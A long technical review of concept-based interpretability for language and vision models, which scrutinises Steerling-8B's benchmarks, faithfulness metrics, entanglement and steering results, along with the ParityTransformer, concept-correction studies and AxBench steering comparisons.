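| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
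|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers on average. That is roughly right for the base models, but the average includes two models from 2023 that Steerling-8B beats. It trails the other four by 8 to 16 points. After instruction tuning, it beats only LLaMA 2 and is about 20 points behind most of the rest.

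LLaDA is the most informative comparison because, like Steerling-8B, it is a diffusion model. The two base models are almost level on HellaSwag (70.3 and 70.5), and Steerling-8B is ahead on a set of school science questions (52.3 to 45.9). LLaDA is far ahead on MMLU (65.9 to 46.4) and GSM8K (70.3 to 44.4). If the bottleneck damaged language ability in general, Steerling-8B would probably do worse on HellaSwag too. Less training and a weaker mix of text seem more likely causes of the gaps, though these results don't rule out that the concept module hurts knowledge and arithmetic in particular.

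The benchmarks give a rough upper limit on how much a concept bottleneck reduces performance. An 8-billion-parameter model can use tens of thousands of named concepts and still perform like an ordinary model from a few years ago. Some of the shortfall comes from the smaller compute budget and some from mistakes that Guide Labs has identified, and nobody yet knows how much comes from the concepts.

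Labelling the training text adds little computation. The annotator is built on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and running it once over 1.5 trillion tokens takes roughly 2% of the computation used to train Steerling-8B.

### The price of a longer vocabulary

Each named concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to calculate its score and one for the vector that the score multiplies. For the whole vocabulary that comes to

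2 × 33,732 × 4,096 ≈ 276 million parameters

There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, but they use only about 54 million parameters. Guide Labs stores two lists of 256 numbers for each unnamed concept and uses shared matrices to convert between these and the full 4,096 numbers. The whole module makes up about 4% of the model.

That share shrinks quickly in larger models, as long as the concept vocabulary stays the same size. Doubling the width of a network roughly doubles the number of parameters for each concept but quadruples the number in each ordinary layer. Madsen and colleagues expect the module to make up less than 1% of a frontier model.

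They also want vocabularies to reach millions of concepts. At Steerling-8B's width, a million named concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the rest of the model. Computation would also grow, since the module scores every concept for every token. These increases could be proportionally smaller in a much larger network. In a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and a width of 16,384, today's vocabulary would take up 0.2% of the parameters and a million concepts about 6.6%.

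Compressing the named concepts the same way as the unnamed ones would reduce the parameters needed for a million named concepts to around 0.5 billion. But the million vectors would then share a 256-dimensional space, making similar concepts harder to separate. When Guide Labs compressed the unnamed concepts in its smaller test model, benchmark scores stayed the same, but the residual accounted for more of each prediction.

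### A bottleneck in every layer

Steerling-8B's module sits after the last layer of the network. All the computation before it, including whatever reasoning produced the concept scores, is as opaque as in any other model. Putting a large dictionary of features into every layer would reveal more, but the dictionaries would take up a great deal of memory and memory bandwidth.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the ParityTransformer, which calculates each feature's direction from the feature's number when needed instead of storing it. Each coordinate of the direction depends on the parity of certain binary digits of that number, meaning whether they include an even or odd number of ones. An even count makes the coordinate positive, and an odd count makes it negative. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so a coordinate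 that depends on the first and third digits is positive, while one that depends on the first and second is negative.

The choice of digits for each coordinate comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, which guarantees that any two directions are nearly at right angles. With a width of 2,048, the cosine between any two directions is at most about 0.04. A table of about 45,000 bits can generate more than 4 million directions.

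Scoring millions of features one by one would still be slow, so the network searches a hierarchy. It scores the features at the top level, keeps the strongest and then scores only the features beneath those.

The resulting sparse list is the only input to the MLP in each layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. No residual gets around it. (The attention part of each layer, which moves information between tokens, remains unrestricted.) This is a real bottleneck in a way that Steerling-8B's module isn't, and it costs far more:

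| | 203 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used by the ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens an ordinary model needed for about the same loss | 2.1 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Extra training text | 9.4 times | 6.7 times |
| Training time per token, compared with an ordinary model | 1.5 to 2.1 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |

Mack and colleagues estimate that the larger model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for transformers in which most of the weights are zero, another design meant to be easier to interpret. Storing the dictionaries in the usual way would have increased the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 4.5 billion parameters and made it take about three times as long per token as an ordinary model.

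The paper concludes that the bottleneck imposes "no obvious ceiling" on capability, because its models match the ordinary ones on standard tests. But the ordinary models were trained on only a fraction of the text, so the match shows that a ParityTransformer can catch up with a lightly trained model and is little evidence of how good it could eventually get. The extra cost seems to fall as the models get larger, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

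The features also come without names, like those of a sparse autoencoder, so the ParityTransformer isn't fully a concept-based model. On an automated test of how well short descriptions fit the features, it did worse than autoencoders trained on an ordinary model. But editing a few features changed its answers more effectively than the same kind of edit did with the autoencoders, which is consistent with the network using these features in its computation.

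### How far this is from the frontier

Steerling-8B took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 500 times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024. The leading developers no longer publish such figures for their best models, but the gap is unlikely to have narrowed since. The ParityTransformer is much further from the scale of the leading models. Its larger version is about the size of GPT-2, which came out in 2019.

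The gap in ability is just as wide. Steerling-8B's base model solved 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises that the best models could mostly solve by 2024. Current models can often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Steerling's approach seems practical at that scale, at least in parameters and computing time. An overhead of 8 to 14 times, like the ParityTransformer's, would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to around $1 billion. Few developers would pay that for interpretability alone, so the ParityTransformer would have to become much cheaper to train before they adopted it.

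Steerling-8B differs from frontier models in training as well as size. Its training stopped after it had learned to imitate good answers to instructions. Frontier models go on to a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which they try out solutions and training rewards the ones that work. Many of their strongest skills in mathematics and programming come from this stage. It could also change what the concepts mean, because rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep the "probability" concept tied to probability. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding rewards for using the right concepts, but they haven't tried it.

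## Do a language model's concept explanations stay faithful as it grows?

Steerling-8B splits the logit of each token it generates into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual, which always sum exactly to the logit. Madsen and colleagues report that such explanations improve with scale, and that a larger model "becomes easier" to understand. Their four metrics improved as their small models grew. But during the main training run of the 8-billion-parameter model, three of the four got worse after starting well, and none of them measures how much of a prediction comes from named concepts.

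### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training gives it five properties:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts what happens when someone changes one of those variables. The predicted and actual changes in the logit may differ by at most a tolerance ξ.
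3. Validity: training has prepared the model for that kind of change, so the result isn't just a reaction to something unfamiliar.
4. Interpretation: each concept's name and description accurately say what its variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the explained part accounts for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest as a residual.

The first three make up causal faithfulness, and the last two semantic faithfulness. A leaky score can be causally faithful, because it raises the logit by exactly the stated amount, but it fails on interpretation. The exact sum guarantees the numbers in an explanation but does not guarantee that the names next to them are accurate.

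The definition leaves ξ and ζ open. With a low enough ζ, a model whose concepts account for 5% of its predictions would pass.

Madsen and colleagues write that an additive bottleneck gives nativeness and exact agreement, with ξ = 0. For Steerling-8B, this depends on what happens to the residual when another part is edited. In the previous section's example, a token had a logit of 5, with 2 from the named part, 1.5 from the unnamed part and 1.5 from the residual. Setting the named part to zero lowers the logit to 3, as the explanation predicts, if the residual keeps its old value. But the model calculates the residual by subtracting the other two parts from its internal state. If it recalculates the residual after the edit, the residual's contribution rises to 3.5 and the logit stays at 5.

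So the agreement is exact only when the person making the edit freezes the residual. The residual is randomly dropped only during training. In normal use, it would compensate for errors in the named scores, so the trained model would write the same text even if all of those scores were wrong.

Even when an explanation correctly states how much a concept contributed to a logit, the concept may have had no effect on the choice of token. Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a concept that adds 3 to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even though its contribution looks large.

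The diffusion design helps most with validity. Guide Labs measures how much a word in the prompt matters by comparing it with a mask, for which an ordinary language model has no trained equivalent. The comparison uses integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from the mask's vector to the word's vector and adds up the effect on the logit. The model was trained on the two ends of this path but not on the points between them, such as a token 40% of the way from a mask to "dice", although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as states the model was trained on.

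### Four metrics

Guide Labs tracks four numbers. Concept loss and independence loss are the training losses from the previous section, measured on new text. Concept contribution is the share of a logit that comes from concepts rather than from the residual. Concept alignment is a 1-to-5 rating of how well the tokens a concept promotes match its name.

| Metric | Better when | After the main run | After the second run | After instruction tuning |
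|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

### Does the model detect the right concepts?

A concept loss of 0.002 looks excellent, but it is an average over 33,732 concepts, and nearly all of them are absent from any one chunk. When Madsen and colleagues evaluated the annotator, it assigned 4.93 million labels to about 597,000 chunks, or roughly 8.3 per chunk. The chance p that a randomly chosen concept is present is therefore about 8.3 / 33,732, or 0.000245. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept this same probability would have an average loss of

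−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.0023

This calculation is rough because the validation text may have more or fewer labels per chunk, and the published 0.002 could have been anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025 before rounding. But guesses that also took into account how common each concept is would score better than 0.0023, still without using the text. So the concept loss can't show that Steerling-8B detects concepts at all.

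The model almost certainly detects known concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reported an AUC of 96.2% for detecting them in new text when the company released the base model's weights in February 2026. AUC doesn't reward a model for calling every concept absent, so it is much better evidence than the loss. But with so many concepts, a model with this score can still make many mistakes. If the figure applies within a single chunk, about 1,300 absent concepts on average score higher than each present one, although a few badly missed concepts could account for most of that. Both measures also treat the annotator's labels as the truth.

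Whether concept detection improves with size depends on the measure. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, tested an earlier design, without a residual, at three sizes and found that the AUC for detecting concepts stayed flat. Madsen and colleagues' concept loss falls as models grow, but a loss can fall because the model assigns more accurate low probabilities to absent concepts, without getting any better at identifying which concepts are present.

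### How much of a prediction has a name?

Concept contribution is

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to the logit, ignoring its sign. Suppose the named concepts contribute 0.5, the unnamed ones 6.5 and the residual 1.0. The score is 7 / 8 = 0.875, almost the same as Steerling-8B's 0.876, yet named concepts account for only about 6% of the total.

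Steerling-8B's actual split between named and unnamed concepts may be much better than this. But the 0.876 and the "over 84%" that Guide Labs gave in February both combine the two, so readers can't tell whether named concepts account for most of either figure or hardly any of it.

The score can also change a lot even when the design of the named concepts stays the same. In a test model with about 1.5 billion parameters, Guide Labs compressed the vectors of the unnamed concepts, and the contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. After the second training run, Steerling-8B uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token. When it uses all of them, four out of five concepts in an explanation have no name from Atlas.

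Some of the unnamed concepts are recognisable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for typing errors and one for broken Unicode characters. Naming them is useful, but it is post-hoc interpretability, with the usual doubts about whether a name fits.

The score also ignores signs, so it can be high even when the concepts' contributions cancel out. If the named concepts add 10 to a logit, the unnamed concepts subtract 10 and the residual adds 2, the score is 20 / 22, or 0.91, even though the logit is 2, which equals the residual's contribution.

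A model without a residual gets a perfect contribution score of 1.0 by construction. The smaller model that Guide Labs trained this way was clearly less capable, as the HellaSwag results in the previous section showed. Removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B seems to do less harm, since Guide Labs reports only a small effect on several benchmarks. These results are compatible because the smaller model never had a residual, while Steerling-8B was trained with one that was sometimes removed.

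The second result is encouraging, and it suggests a stricter way to run the model, with the residual switched off. The named and unnamed concepts together would then determine the output, and the problem with agreement would disappear. It would be more informative to switch off the unnamed concepts as well and measure how much of the model's ability remains.

Guide Labs describes the residual in its software documentation as a "small correction term". If concepts contribute 0.876 of the total, the residual makes up about an eighth. That is small on average, but it could still change which of two tokens with similar logits ranks higher.

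### Do the names fit?

Guide Labs measures alignment by multiplying a concept's vector by the last layer's weights to find the tokens the concept promotes most. Mistral Small then rates how well those tokens match the concept's name and description. A rating of 3 means some tokens fit but many are off topic, and 4 means most fit, so an average of 3.77 is fairly good.

As in Atlas, Mistral judges names that it wrote. More importantly, it is not given the text in which the model gives the concept a high score. A "probability" concept could promote "odds" and "dice" and still be active in recipes. The test also works less well for concepts such as sarcasm, which no short list of tokens expresses.

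Madsen and colleagues regard alignment as a test of something training doesn't directly target. That was true of the main run, but the second run included short phases that taught the model to produce a concept's most characteristic words when someone turns that concept up, which is close to what the metric rewards. Alignment still rose only from 3.73 to 3.77.

For the interpretation condition, they also rely on a study with human annotators. They picked 100 concepts and listed the words with the highest lift for each one:

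lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

A word that makes up 1% of the text labelled with a concept but 0.1% of all text has a lift of 10. Nine annotators saw only these word lists. They said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and called them incoherent or noisy in 17%.

Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names other annotators wrote. The names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

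This is decent evidence that Atlas is good at naming groups of text. But the words came from the labelled corpus, not from Steerling-8B, so the study doesn't test whether the model's "probability" variable represents probability. To test that, researchers could show people the passages where the variable is most active, along with some where it is only slightly active, and ask what the passages have in common.

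### Late in training, the two parts became entangled

The independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of the main run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Concept loss had been rising slowly since early in the run, and alignment had slipped from a peak near 4. Only concept contribution clearly improved, from 0.62 to 0.85.

Entanglement can mislead readers of an explanation. If a named "contract law" concept and an unnamed one both respond to legal text, the explanation might show a contribution of 1 from the named concept and leave another 3 in the unnamed part. The reader would then underestimate how much the law mattered to the prediction.

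Madsen and colleagues blame two simultaneous changes. The share of masked tokens was climbing towards 80%, and the model was receiving the correct concept labels less often, so the last layer relied more on predicted ones. Their explanation is plausible, though the main evidence for it is the timing.

Guide Labs' small test models had not shown the problem. The runs behind its scaling forecasts could not have revealed the effect of heavier masking, because it sampled the masking rate uniformly from the same range throughout. Guide Labs noticed the rise during the main run, but expected some of the worrying metrics to recover and continued.

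The second run went back to even masking, added a penalty for overlap between the residual and the named part, and dropped more of the residual during training. The independence loss fell by 19%, but because all three changes were made at once, it is unclear which of them helped.

After instruction tuning, the loss rose 85%, to 2.863. Madsen and colleagues write that it "does decrease", but this is probably a slip, because they add that the change indicates more overlap, which would mean a higher loss. The instruction-tuned model, which is the version most people would want to talk to, is therefore the most entangled of the three. They suggest that its concepts are harder to predict than those in ordinary text because the concepts in a user's question can differ a lot from those in the answer.

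A loss of 1.546 or 2.863 is also hard to interpret on its own. The formula uses covariance, so doubling the length of all the vectors multiplies the loss by 16 even if the two parts are no more closely related. In the small models, the last phase of training cut the loss by a factor of 3 to 10, mostly through changes to the concept module's settings.

### Did the small models predict the large one?

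Madsen and colleagues fitted two formulas to each metric m in the small models. The first uses only the training compute C:

m = e ± A × C^(−β)

Here e is the value the metric approaches with unlimited compute, and A and β set how fast it gets there. The second formula has separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

| Metric | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and text | Steerling-8B |
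|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |

Most of these forecasts are close, which is impressive given how much larger Steerling-8B's training run was. The match on concept loss is less meaningful. Madsen and colleagues say their forecast was within 0.0004, but that margin is larger than the gap between a loss of 0.002 and the loss of 0.0023 from guessing.

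The paper emphasises that Steerling-8B's independence loss was lower than the forecast from compute. But the formula based on parameters and text fits the small diffusion models better, explaining 94% of the variation in this metric compared with 75% for the compute formula. Steerling-8B's actual loss was 2.5 times what that better-fitting formula predicted. Independence loss is the only metric on which the two forecasts differ greatly, so it is the one where a prediction could most easily have failed.

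The fits are also a weak basis for predictions about much larger models. For alignment, the 90% interval for e in the compute-based formula runs from about 3.8 to 5. The results from the small models are therefore consistent both with concepts eventually matching their names perfectly and with alignment having already stopped improving.

Training choices affected alignment more than size did. The test model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an alignment score of about 3.7 after no more than 30 billion tokens, close to Steerling-8B's score after 1.35 trillion. When Guide Labs gradually stopped supplying the smaller model with correct concept labels, its alignment stalled near 2.6. Concept loss and independence improve mainly with more parameters, while alignment improves mainly with more text, so no single way of dividing compute between parameters and text is best for all three.

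Ismail and colleagues had reached a more modest conclusion with their earlier metrics. Independence improved with scale, but detection and the degree to which each concept concentrates its influence on a few tokens stayed flat. It is still useful to know that none of the three measures got worse, since a larger network has more ways to route information around its concepts.

### What can outsiders check?

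A discussion of the release on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised the worry that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This objection has some force because an intact residual cancels out any error in the concept scores. But the model seems to work well without its residual, so the concepts as a whole must carry much of the information the last layer needs. This doesn't settle whether the named concepts, the only ones trained with labels, affect the model's decisions.

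Anyone with the weights could measure how much the named concepts contribute. Guide Labs' code includes a notebook that splits each token's logit into named, unnamed and residual parts. Running it over a large and varied sample of text would replace the made-up 6% above with a measured figure. People outside the company can run the model on their own hardware. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes doing so in a hands-on trial, which didn't test the metrics.

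The claims about training are much harder to check. Guide Labs released the code for running the model but not the code for training it. Anyone testing whether the named and unnamed parts would become entangled again would need that code, the labelled corpus and roughly the 161,000 GPU-hours that the main run took.

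## Can people correct or steer a model through its concepts?

Someone who sees that a CBM has missed a bone spur can set the bone spur's score to 1 and get a new arthritis grade without retraining the model. With an ordinary network, a doctor can only accept the grade or ignore it. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a radiologist could enter a finding before the model processes the X-ray, which would be very hard to do by editing pixels.

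Researchers call this kind of edit an intervention, and it also serves as a test. If correcting a model's concepts doesn't make it more accurate, the model probably isn't using them in the way their names suggest.

### Simulated experts

Koh and colleagues ran the first of these tests in 2020, without human users. A program replaced the model's scores with the true labels, a few at a time, and the researchers plotted the error against the number of corrections. According to later figures from Margeloiu and colleagues, correcting all ten scores of an independently trained knee model would cut its error from 0.44 to 0.16.

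A simulated expert never makes mistakes or gets bored. For the bird photographs, it also supplies details that a person couldn't see in the image. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that the labels describe the species, so a bird photographed from behind can still be labelled "striped breast".

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a "human intervention" experiment in which a program adds the top concept of the correct class to an image's caption. This raised accuracy on the most frequently confused classes by 12 to 14 percentage points. But the test practically gives the model the answer, because choosing the concept requires knowing the correct class, and a person who already knew the class wouldn't need the model to predict it.

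### Why a correction can backfire

Even simulated corrections can introduce errors. When Shi and colleagues raised the scores of the concepts that a detector had found in each bird photograph, 61% of the wrong predictions became right (roughly 830 photographs), but 10% of the right ones became wrong (roughly 440). Some of the detector's labels may have been wrong, but correct labels can cause the same problem.

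One reason is leakage. In the earlier black-beak example, a score of 0.90 meant species A and 0.99 meant species B. If a user sees that species A's beak is black and raises its score to 1, the logit goes from −5 to 5 and the model's prediction changes from species A to species B. The user was right about the beak, but the edit erased the extra information about species that the predictor relied on.

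Correlated concepts make a model harder to correct even without leakage. Suppose a model separates geckos from salamanders by computing "scales" minus "moist skin", so a gecko gets 1 and a salamander gets −1. It scores a wet salamander 1 for "scales" and 0 for "moist skin", and so mistakes it for a gecko. If a user sets "scales" to 0, the total is 0, a tie. The user also has to correct "moist skin", although a person would infer the second correction from the first. Some newer designs learn how concepts relate, so that one correction can update the others.

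The third problem is the size of the vocabulary. Checking a single passage for every concept in Atlas would take 47 hours at five seconds per concept. Steerling-8B uses at most 32 named concepts per token, but a 500-token answer could still involve 16,000 scores.

### Choosing what to ask and rehearsing the answer

If a user can check only a few concepts, the model should present the ones that matter most. *Measuring What Matters* allows a fixed number of corrections per example and uses them on the concepts most likely to change the prediction.

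For example, the blackbird detector from the first section had a logit of 1.3, with scores of 0.9 for "red shoulder patch", 0.2 for "hooked beak" and 0.7 for "black body", and weights of 2, −1 and 1. The black body score is the least certain, but changing it to 0 would lower the logit only to 0.6. Changing the beak score to 1 would lower it to 0.5. Only the red patch score can flip the answer on its own, so a user with time to check one concept should check that one. Ranking concepts this way makes a long vocabulary more manageable, but the ranking depends on the model's own scores and weights. A policy that also relies on the model's confidence could skip a concept that the model got wrong with high confidence.

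Another approach is to simulate corrections during training. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) replaces each concept's predicted probability with its true value a quarter of the time, so the predictor learns to use corrected scores. An earlier model, IntCEM, also adds a loss for its performance after simulated corrections.

IntCEM responds well to corrections, but it is a poor choice if most users never make any, because its concept scores were less accurate in the same paper's comparison. On a set of animal photographs, its concept AUC was 84.3%, compared with 94.8% for a similar model without the extra loss.

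### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections to many leaky models work worst when the models struggle with unusual images, which is when an expert's help should be most valuable.

Researchers added random black and white specks to test images and then corrected the concepts. Once every concept was right, an ordinary concept bottleneck model was equally accurate on clean and noisy images, because its predictor received the same concept values for both. A concept embedding model was much less accurate on the noisy images. Correcting a concept in this model selects its "present" or "absent" vector, but both vectors depend on the image, so the noise distorts them. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

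Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part that is the same for every image and a residual part that depends on the image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × residual part

H(p) is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability, in bits. If the model is 99% sure about a concept, H is about 0.08 and the residual keeps 92% of its strength. At 50%, H is 1 and the residual disappears. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images, so this scaling removes much of the distorted information.

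After corrections on noisy images, MixCEM beat the concept embedding model by up to about 48% on an animal task with a short concept list. On most tasks, it was also at least roughly as accurate as a classifier that saw only the corrected concepts, which is a sensible minimum. The main exceptions were CIFAR-10 and, briefly, a set of celebrity faces. The researchers attribute these to unreliable concept labels, which came from CLIP for CIFAR-10 and from people's subjective judgments for the faces. The unreliable CLIP labels are a concern for large vocabularies, which depend on machine labels.

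MixCEM also needs expert corrections to classify noisy images accurately. With 5% noise, a shortened concept list and no corrections, it classified only 29.7% of birds correctly, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. On clean images, MixCEM classified 74.5% correctly. Experts can't supply the missing concepts if an image is too degraded for them to read.

The same first author later argued that leakage can be benign. The two positions are compatible, but leakage that looks benign on familiar images may not be benign on others.

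### What real users do

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let some participants edit a CBM's concept scores. In their larger study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a CBM, and only 23 of the 52 who could adjust its scores with sliders did so. Editing seemed to help players with the less accurate of two models, but the difference across all groups was not statistically significant. In a smaller study with 12 dermatology participants, edits often made the concept scores more accurate without improving the model's diagnoses.

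Bogani and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 705 participants. In one study people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Everyone classified ten items, which the researchers chose so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. They also limited the model to six concepts.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
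|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can edit | 83% | 83% |

Showing the concepts may help people catch the model's mistakes. On emails that the model misclassified, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. Letting participants edit the concepts added almost nothing on average.

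Bogani and colleagues are more positive about editing because a third of the people who could edit never did. Without those people, accuracy on sparrows in the editing group rises to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). But this comparison, unlike the one in the table, is no longer between randomly assigned groups, and people who choose to edit may be more careful. The researchers reply that carefulness can't be the whole explanation because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. This is some evidence against that explanation, though care might matter more when comparing photographs of sparrows than when reading emails.

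Users also missed most of the concept errors. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. At those rates, if 10 of 100 concepts were wrong, users would fix about three and wrongly change four or five others. For emails, where some concepts were vaguer, such as "operational tone", the rates were 22% and 9%, so users would fix about two and wrongly change eight. Users probably made some of these edits as experiments, but they were still much less accurate than simulations, which assume perfect corrections. They also had only six concepts to check, and the researchers had made sure that all the bird concepts were clearly visible.

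Editing may work better when the user is the authority on the concept. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender in which people edited the concepts that described their interests, and its accuracy improved by 20–47%.

### Steering a language model

In a language model, the closest equivalent is steering, which pushes the text toward or away from a concept by changing the model's internal activations. There is usually no correct answer to compare the result with, so researchers check whether the concept appears and whether the text is still good.

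*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from a list of named SAE features, 500 at a time, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without. Each method then had to make Gemma work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2.

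The benchmark also tested whether each method could detect the concept in existing text.

| Method | What it does | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
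| SAE | Uses the feature with the concept's name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Learns a direction that detects the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs did worse than simple subtraction on both tests, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own list. Prompting was by far the best method for steering. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE score stayed at about 0.16. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a more capable model would plausibly follow instructions better.

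Poor names explain some of the SAEs' trouble, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept at most the 50 best matches per site. These features steered about as well as LoRA on several sites, though not as well as prompting. So an SAE does contain some features that steer well, but these results are little evidence about the rest of the roughly 131,000 features in each SAE.

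### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B should be easier to steer, because each named concept already has a vector that the model uses. Madsen and colleagues scale that vector and add it to the internal state at every masked position, in a chosen layer and every layer after it. They choose the scale for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept.

This edit is less exact than the additive design seems to allow. The added vector passes through several opaque layers before it affects the logits, and those layers can change its effect in ways that can't be predicted from the sum. Changing a concept's contribution at the last layer would shift the logits by a known amount.

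For 72 random concepts, the model wrote 128 tokens and Mistral rated the text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After the main run, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After the main run, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
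| After the second run, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main run, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting but made the text worse. For about a third of the concepts, adding the concept's own vector left its score near zero at every steering strength. This can happen because the model uses one vector to score a concept and a different one to express it. An explanation of the steered text would then leave out the injected concept.

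Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model had never seen an injection and didn't know how to respond, so they taught it in the second run. In four short phases, training injected a concept's vector at tokens that express the concept and added two losses:

- The respond loss is −ln k, where k is the concept's score at that token. A score of 0.01 costs 4.6, and a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1.
- The express loss is −ln P, where P is the total probability of the words most typical of the concept. For "probability" these might be "odds" and "dice".

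The combined score rose from 1.020 to 1.148. Better general training accounted for part of the gain, since in a shorter experiment on 10 billion tokens, the score reached 1.088 without the steering phases and 1.189 with them. The phases had little effect on ordinary benchmarks.

The prompting score of 1.156 comes from the older model, so comparing it with 1.148 for steering doesn't show that steering has caught up. The comparison of the two checkpoints doesn't include a new prompting score, but prompting probably improved too, because the second run improved the model a great deal in other ways. The prompt was also very basic, just the concept's name and description in front of the text, and this version of the model hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

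Averaging also makes the results look better than they are. If one text scores 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages and the combined score are 1, even though neither text is useful. Madsen and colleagues also calculated the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, which gave 0.963 for the final model.

### Does steering show what a concept means?

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering would confirm a feature's "ground truth" label, because steering is a causal experiment. But the experiment shows only what the feature causes when someone forces it to a high value on every token, not how the model normally uses it. The effect can also depend heavily on the steering strength. In an extreme example, Hewitt's vectors steer toward different tasks at different strengths.

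AxBench provides clear evidence that detecting a concept and steering a model to produce it are separate abilities. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

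Steering can succeed in Steerling-8B for an even simpler reason. The last layer turns each concept's vector directly into higher logits for certain words. Adding enough of the "probability" vector will therefore tend to produce "odds" and "dice", even if the model normally chooses those words through its unnamed concepts or the residual. The express loss rewards this behaviour.

Removing a concept where it is naturally active would be more revealing, but Steerling-8B's removal method has a similar flaw. It pushes the internal state away from the concept and also lowers the logit of every word the concept's vector promotes. (It leaves other words' logits alone because simply subtracting the vector for academic publishing made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely.) The promoted words will therefore become rarer whether or not the concept contributed to the model choosing them.

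Guide Labs wants people to be able to trace a bad output to a concept and fix it without retraining. The 72-concept test only measures whether steering can make the model bring up a topic. A more useful test would give people the model's real mistakes, let them find the responsible concept among the 33,732, and count how many mistakes they fix and how many new ones they cause.

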